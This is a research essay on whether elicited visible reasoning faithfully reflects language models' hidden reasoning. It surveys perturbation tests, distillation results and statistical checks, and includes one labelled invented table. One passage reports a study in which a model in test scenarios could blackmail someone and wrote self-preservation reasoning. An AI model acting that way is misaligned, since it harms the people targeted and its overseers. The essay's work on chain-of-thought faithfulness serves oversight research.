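Elicited reasoning raised accuracy by 43 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 63 points for GLM-5.2, which is far too much to be run-to-run variation. So reasoning in the visible output helped these models solve the problems.

The models may not have solved the problems in their ordinary way. With the hidden channel off, the visible text replaced the internal trace, so the accuracy figures compare two ways of doing the task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was slightly more accurate with visible reasoning, and GLM-5.2 was somewhat less accurate. The visible traces were also longer, which might have helped or hurt accuracy.

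The average accuracies also only loosely limit how many results changed. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracies of 70.0% and 73.3% are consistent with anywhere from 3.3% to 56.7% of results switching between right and wrong. For GLM-5.2, the range is 5.6% to 25.8%. With ten runs per problem in each condition, a researcher could narrow these ranges by comparing how often each model solved each problem with and without its hidden channel. Luo and colleagues report the spread across the ten rounds, which reflects randomness in the runs but not the choice of those 80 problems.

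Their results for closed models are similarly mixed. On the same problems, Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 77.5% with hidden reasoning to 81.3% with elicited reasoning, a gain of three problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 97.5% to 91.3%, a loss of five.

The wording of the elicitation also affected accuracy. On problems from one competition, a version that urged GPT-5.6 Sol to deliberate as much as possible raised its accuracy from 84.8% to 93.9%. Luo and colleagues note that their method doesn't correspond to any fixed level of the model's own reasoning effort. A researcher could therefore adjust the wording until accuracy matched the model's usual level, without making the reasoning any more like its usual reasoning.

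### Checks for a future study

A study that wanted to show that its elicitation left the model's behaviour alone could make these checks:

- Run the ordinary prompt several times on every question, and the eliciting prompt as often. This gives R01 its baseline and shows how much the answers vary anyway. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), which compared successive versions of two small models, recommends at least three samples per question. It found that single runs missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed.

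- Compare the answers question by question, and report excess churn beside the change in accuracy. Releasing the individual answers would let other researchers run McNemar's test or an equivalence test with a margin of their own.

- Include changes from one wrong answer to another. The usual definition of flips leaves them out, and Dutta and colleagues found that adding them on multiple-choice tests raised the count by another 20% to 40%. Matching wrong answers are especially informative. Two different methods will both give 90 for 18 × 5, but if a model answers 80 under both prompts, it has probably made the same mistake twice.

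- Compare the lengths of r0 and r1. A much shorter r1 suggests that the prompt moved work out of the hidden channel or made the model skip checks. A much longer one may leave too little space for the answer.

- Count refusals separately. If a model answers the ordinary prompt and refuses the eliciting one, its behaviour has changed, even if its reasoning on the remaining questions is the same as ever. Leaving refusals out would hide this, and counting them as wrong answers would make the model look worse at mathematics.

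- Score the same responses with a second method of finding the answer. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), changing only the evaluator moved accuracy on a science benchmark by 61 to 67 points on average. Singh raised one model's score on grade-school mathematics from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing the rule that extracts the answer. A fall of 4.8 points could easily come from such a rule if the eliciting prompt changes the layout of the reply.

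- Test whether the two prompts produce the same distribution of internal traces. With five traces per question under each prompt, a researcher can compare the average overlap within a prompt with the average overlap between prompts. Shuffling the prompt labels within each question a few thousand times then shows how often chance would produce a gap as large as the real one. A large enough study will detect even a trivial difference, so the size of the gap matters as well as its significance.

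With an open-weight model, researchers can also measure the change without relying on word overlap. They take an ordinary trace, r0, and calculate the log probability the model assigns to that exact text after the ordinary prompt and after the eliciting prompt. The difference between the two, averaged over many ordinary traces, estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is zero if the eliciting prompt has no effect on the internal text, no matter how much the model's wording varies from run to run.

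Dutta and colleagues found that the KL divergence between compressed models and their originals closely tracked flips, or changed answers, with a rank correlation of 0.981 on the MMLU benchmark. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) studies how these differences in probability lead to flips. Both papers concern compression, so the link between divergence and flips would need to be tested for prompt changes. Almost any edit to a prompt will produce some divergence, so the divergence from a harmless edit, such as a new date, would be a useful baseline.

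## Which tests can connect the visible text to the answer?

Lu and colleagues write that distinguishing faithful exposure of the model's internal reasoning from imitation of a reasoning style will require matching the traces step by step and perturbing them. Their revised paper adds a step-matching metric, step F1, but no perturbation test. Their results therefore show how closely the texts agree, but not whether the answer depends on either text.

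In a perturbation test, a researcher changes the reasoning text and checks whether the answer changes too. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced several such tests that later studies build on. Each test is meant to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, not to prove that a trace is faithful.

To illustrate the tests, suppose a model is asked how many pens a shop sells if it sells 14 boxes of 23 pens and 6 boxes of 17 pens. The model writes "14 times 23 is 322. 6 times 17 is 102. 322 plus 102 is 424", and answers 424.

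### Cutting the trace short

A researcher can keep only the beginning of the trace and make the model answer immediately. If the answer changes, the missing text probably contributed to the original answer. If it stays the same, the model may have settled on the answer before writing the rest.

Lanham and colleagues did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests. The traces averaged four sentences, and the researchers cut them after each sentence. In a separate experiment, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. The last two columns show roughly how often a cut or a mistake changed the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

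| Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cuts | Effect of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model could answer nearly all the ARC Easy questions without reasoning, so cutting the trace could hardly make a difference. This shows that the model didn't need the trace, but not that the trace was false, since a person who already knows the answer to a sum can still write out the correct working.

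On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet cutting the reasoning changed many answers. A trace can influence the answer without improving it, so the accuracy gain from reasoning is a poor measure of how much the model relies on the text.

The model's ability to work without writing can also make the test misleading. If the researcher cuts the pen trace after "6 times 17 is 102", the model can probably add 322 and 102 without writing out the sum and still answer 424. The test would then count the last sentence as unnecessary, even though it describes the sum the model did.

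The most extreme version removes the whole trace. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replaced each trace with three dots and counted the original trace as faithful if the answer changed. This also provides a baseline for the other tests. If the model answers 424 with no working, an unchanged answer after a partial cut shows very little.

Li, Yang and colleagues cut reasoning traces short to test whether the steps that models wrote after apparently settling on an answer contributed to the final answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when they cut a trace at one of these steps than when they cut it at a random step, which supports their view that much of this text is unnecessary. But if these steps tend to come late in a trace, part of the difference arises because cutting there leaves more of the working.

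### Inserting an error

Suppose the researcher changes 322 to 332 in the visible trace, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the model answers 434, it has used the altered text. If it answers 424, it has either corrected the error or worked out the answer without using the altered text.

In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, the model had to find 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20%. The model then got 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%.

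On all eight tests, adding a mistake to the trace changed the answer more often than cutting the trace short. This may be because a mistake leads the model towards a different answer, while a cut only removes help. But the model also rewrote the rest of its trace after each mistake, and rewriting alone can change an answer. A control should therefore cut the trace at the same place, leave the earlier text unaltered and let the model write the rest.

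Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a much larger test of inserted errors. They took questions that the model Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly, altered one step and made the model continue from the altered text. They did not ask for the answer in a separate message, because that would give the model an opportunity to start again from the question. These are the results for 21,238 continuations:

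| Benchmark | Original accuracy | Ignored the error | Openly corrected it | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model followed errors more often on the harder benchmarks, but the edits also differed. Jia and Mu changed numbers or operations in GSM8K and inserted misleading statements in the others. To separate difficulty from the kind of edit, they changed numbers in a harder arithmetic task, and the model followed 64.5% of those errors. It followed only 6.5% of misleading statements in GSM8K, so difficulty seems to explain most of the gap. The kind of edit still mattered on the harder arithmetic task, where the model followed 18.6% of misleading statements.

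The order of these rates is more certain than their exact values. When people checked a random sample of continuations, they found that the model had followed the error in 24% of cases from BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The program had marked some correct answers as wrong. The rates people found were 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K.

On an easy question, Gemma can solve the problem again and ignore an error in its written reasoning, but on a hard one it may follow the error because it can't check the step. The difference therefore doesn't show that its reasoning is honest on hard questions and fake on easy ones. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning on most tasks, as one would expect if they could solve more of the questions unaided.

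How a model repairs an error shows more about faithfulness than its final answer does. Suppose the altered step gives 14 times 23 as 332, and the model continues with "6 times 17 is 102, so the total is 424". The answer is right, but the text doesn't explain it, since 332 and 102 make 434. If the model had first written "wait, 14 times 23 is 322", the text would still explain the answer.

*RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts false reasoning into models' output, calls the first kind of repair a silent correction and counts it as unfaithful even though the answer is right.

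Sorting repairs into silent and open ones is difficult, though. When Jia and Mu gave a language model four versions of the grading instructions, the share of repairs it classed as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Careful human grading seems possible, since two people who graded 500 continuations agreed on 97.4% of them.

### Removing or rewriting one step

A researcher who deletes "14 times 23 is 322" from the finished trace will probably find no effect on the answer, because "322 plus 102 is 424" is still there. Deletion works best if the researcher also removes everything that depends on the deleted step.

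*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) measures each step's causal effect on the answer the model gives if it has to stop there. It calls steps with a real effect "true-thinking" and the others "decorative". The "decorative" label can misdescribe a step that checks earlier work. If a model multiplies 14 by 23 a second time and gets 322 again, the check doesn't affect the answer, but it would have if the first product had been wrong.

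Li, Yang and colleagues replaced the text of steps that came after the model had apparently settled on an answer, and accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points. Replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more, which makes it less likely that the steps after the apparent decision were useful checks.

Edits by a researcher have another drawback, which is that the model might never have written the altered text itself. It may react to the strangeness of the text instead of its content. Resampling avoids this by making the model write the step again, many times, and comparing what follows. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses the results to measure how much a step affects a later sentence:

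importance = P(later sentence appears, step kept) − P(later sentence appears, step replaced by one with a different meaning)

Suppose "322 plus 102 is 424" appears in 90% of continuations when the model has written "14 times 23 is 322", and in 60% when it started differently. The first step's importance for that sentence is then 0.30. A sentence counts as present if the continuation contains one with a similar enough meaning, even if the wording differs.

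When a step is replaced only once, the model may still multiply 14 by 23 a few sentences later, as the 60% shows. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore keeps resampling until the content is gone from the rest of the trace. The step's resilience is the number of attempts this takes, and its effect is the change in the outcome once the content is absent. A step with high resilience may be essential to the solution, or the model may just write it out of habit.

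*Thought Branches* applied this to scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did, although a reader might easily take them for the motive. The paper also found that edits the model had not written itself had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with resampling, so finding no effect from a handmade edit is weak evidence that a step doesn't matter.

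### Giving the trace to a fresh run

If a trace contains the reasons for an answer, a new run of the model that is given the trace should reach the same answer. The researcher has to remove the final answer from the trace first, or the model can just copy it.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) provides a way to think about this test. In faithful reasoning, information passes from the prompt P through the chain of thought C to the answer A. The trace is sufficient if the prompt adds nothing about the answer once the trace is known:

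I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

The conditional mutual information on the left side measures how much P still reveals about A when C is given. The trace must also be necessary, meaning that the model didn't get the answer directly from the prompt.

If the model gets both the pen question and the trace in a fresh run, an answer of 424 is weak evidence that it used the trace, because it could have worked out the answer from the question. Withholding the question helps, but traces often restate it. A better test is to give the model the original question with a conflicting trace, written for 15 boxes of 23 pens and ending just before the total. If the model follows the trace, it will answer 447 (345 plus 102). It may answer 424 either because it followed the question or because it noticed the mismatch, so the researcher should read any explanation it gives.

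Passing the test doesn't show where the trace came from, because a textbook solution to the pen question would also lead a fresh run to 424. Wrong answers are more informative. If the original run answered 414 and its exposed trace repeatedly led fresh runs to 414, the trace probably contains the cause of the mistake, since a correct solution written by someone else would not lead them to that answer.

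Even then, the trace may leave out something that influenced the original run. *Thought Branches* found that unmentioned hints gradually influenced the reasoning, and that this effect persisted after the researchers removed the hint. A fresh run could therefore reach the hinted answer by continuing a partial trace, without seeing the hint.

### The same edit in both traces

These tests show whether the model uses the text of a single trace. For an elicited response, a researcher also wants to know whether the internal trace (r1) and the exposed trace (r2) play the same role in producing the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research by Xiong and colleagues suggesting that internal traces may be more faithful than visible output, so a result for r1 may not hold for r2.

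Suppose r1 and r2 both solve the pen question as shown earlier, and the model is open-weight, so the researcher can edit both. The researcher changes 322 to 332 in one of them, deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue to an answer. If the edit is in r1, the model finishes r1, writes a new r2 and then answers. If the edit is in r2, the model finishes r2 and answers with the original r1 still in its context.

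These invented results show the number of answers in 100 continuations under each condition:

| Condition | 424 | 434 | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 cut, no error | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| r1 cut, error inserted | 38 | 57 | 5 |
| r2 cut, no error | 98 | 0 | 2 |
| r2 cut, error inserted | 91 | 6 | 3 |
| r2 cut, no error, r1 removed | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| r2 cut, error inserted, r1 removed | 40 | 55 | 5 |

Placing the error in r1 raises the share of 434s by 57 points, but placing it in r2 raises the share by only 6. When the researcher removes r1, the effect of the error in r2 rises to 55 points, so the model can use the visible text. When r1 is available, the model apparently takes the correct product from there instead. The difference between 57 and 55 points is well within sampling error, since its standard error is about 7 points.

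This pattern can occur even when r2 is perfectly accurate. If the model calculates in r1 and then copies the calculation into r2, the copy may have no further effect on the answer. The evidence that r2 is accurate would then be r1's effect on the answer and the close match between the two texts.

A large effect for r2 and almost none for r1 would suggest that the model solved the problem again in its visible reply. The exposed trace could then be a better guide to the answer than the internal one, even if R12 were low. But a model that spotted the error in r1 before finishing it would produce the same numbers, so the researcher would have to read the continuations to tell the two cases apart. If neither edit had an effect, the question would probably be too easy, and the researcher should try a harder one.

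Two equally large effects wouldn't prove that r2 reports r1 either, because a model could rely on two separate solutions. Repeating the test on every step would help. If r2 reports r1, the same steps should usually matter in both, once the researcher accounts for the model still having access to r1 when it reads r2.

Lu and colleagues' two requirements belong together because the same edit can be made to both traces only if their steps match. Suppose r2 instead starts with 17 pens in each of the 20 boxes, which makes 340, and then adds the 84 extra pens in the larger boxes. The answer is still 424, but 322 never appears, so it can't be changed to 332. The step matching would already have shown that r2 describes a different method.

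Jia and Mu ran the closest published test, on a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They altered steps in the text that the model wrote after its internal trace, and the model followed only 5.1% of the errors on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu attribute these low rates to training that taught the model to check itself. But if the intact internal trace was still in its context, the model may have taken the right value from it, as in the invented example. Repeating the test without the internal trace would distinguish the two explanations.

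### Does a student's progress show that a trace is genuine?

A different kind of test measures functional utility, or how much a student model learns from the traces. Lu and colleagues report that students trained on exposed traces reached 96.7% of the result achieved by students trained on internal traces. This figure depends heavily on how they calculated it, so it may not show that the exposed traces are nearly perfect copies.

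The figure matches the sum of the student's scores on five benchmarks when the teacher was Qwen3-32B. The total was 161.9 with exposed traces and 167.4 with internal ones. Other training material gives these totals:

| Training material | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | Coding | Total of all five | Share of internal-trace total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 2.2 | 15.8 | 133.8 | 79.9% |
| Answers only | 25.4 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 77.5 | 46.3% |
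| Summaries of the reasoning | 69.8 | 4.4 | 16.8 | 129.3 | 77.2% |
| Reconstructed traces | 71.4 | 20.0 | 9.2 | 131.3 | 78.4% |
| Exposed traces | 72.8 | 17.8 | 15.8 | 161.9 | 96.7% |
| Internal traces | 70.0 | 15.6 | 15.8 | 167.4 | 100% |

Without training, the student would have reached 79.9% of the total it scored after training on internal traces. Training on internal traces added 33.6 points to its total, and training on exposed traces added 28.1, or 84% as much. Lu and colleagues kept only exposed traces that ended in the correct answer. Without that filter, the exposed-trace total falls from 96.7% to 95.1% of the internal-trace total, and the exposed-trace gain falls from 84% to 76% of the internal-trace gain.

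On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the student did better after training on exposed traces than on internal ones, which left it slightly worse than no training. A student's progress therefore doesn't measure authenticity, because by that measure the exposed traces would be more authentic than the internal ones. In another test, on questions that require combining several facts, a student scored 67.3% after training on Qwen3-14B's exposed traces, 62.7% with its internal traces and 63.0% with only its answers.

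Some of these differences are also small. The AIME 2025 scores are all multiples of one ninetieth, so the gap between 17.8% and 15.6% is probably two correct answers out of 90. Lu and colleagues chose the version of each student that had improved most on these same benchmarks, which tends to inflate the scores.

Reconstructed traces show more directly that text can be useful for training without being the original model's own reasoning. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the method, used a separate model to reconstruct reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.4% on MATH500 after they trained it on the reconstructed reasoning, compared with 16.4% after they trained it on the answers and summaries themselves. Lu and colleagues had mixed results with reconstructed traces.

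In some of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a student model learned more from reconstructions than from the real traces. They suggest that this is because real traces can contain backtracking and dead ends, while the reconstructions mostly go straight to the answer. A faithful copy has to include the dead ends, so removing them could make an exposed trace less faithful but more useful.

A student can also improve without any of the teacher's reasoning. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained students only on a teacher's actions and left the reasoning section empty. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, Qwen3-4B rose from 7% to 18% and Qwen3-32B from 12% to 25%. When the students could reason again, they reasoned in their own style while acting like the teacher. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised Qwen3-4B to 35%.

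Leaving out the reasoning can still do harm. Training on answers alone lowered the MATH500 score of Lu and colleagues' student from 71.0% to 25.4%. An agent's actions reveal much more about how it did a task than a final answer does, and Kopiczko and colleagues also limited how far their student could drift from its original behaviour.

OpenAI's November 2026 study provides the best opposing evidence. It trained copies of the same student model on either a teacher's exact traces or what users normally see, including reasoning summaries. The exact traces generally transferred more cybersecurity skill after the first round of training, so the detail in a genuine trace can be valuable.

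The advantage was smaller after further training. Asianet Newsable reports that it persisted at higher inference budgets, when the student could use more computation to answer. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student trained on exact traces was ahead only at the largest budget tested, and the student trained on summaries was ahead at lower ones. Judging authenticity by which student did better would therefore give different answers at different budgets.

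OpenAI also knew from the start which traces were exact. Its result shows that training on genuine traces can improve a student model more than training on summaries, but the reverse inference, that a trace is genuine because it improved the student, is much weaker. Suppose genuine traces improve a student 95% of the time and invented but sound solutions 80% of the time. If a trace is equally likely to be either, seeing the student improve raises the probability that it is genuine only from 50% to 54%.

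For a closed model, the improvement of a student model trained on its visible reasoning may be the only one of these results that an outsider can obtain. Lu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter student on visible reasoning from Gemini 3.5 Flash, and its AIME 2025 score rose from 11.1% to 22.2%. The visible reasoning was useful for training, but the student could have learned just as much from a clear solution that Gemini wrote for the reply.
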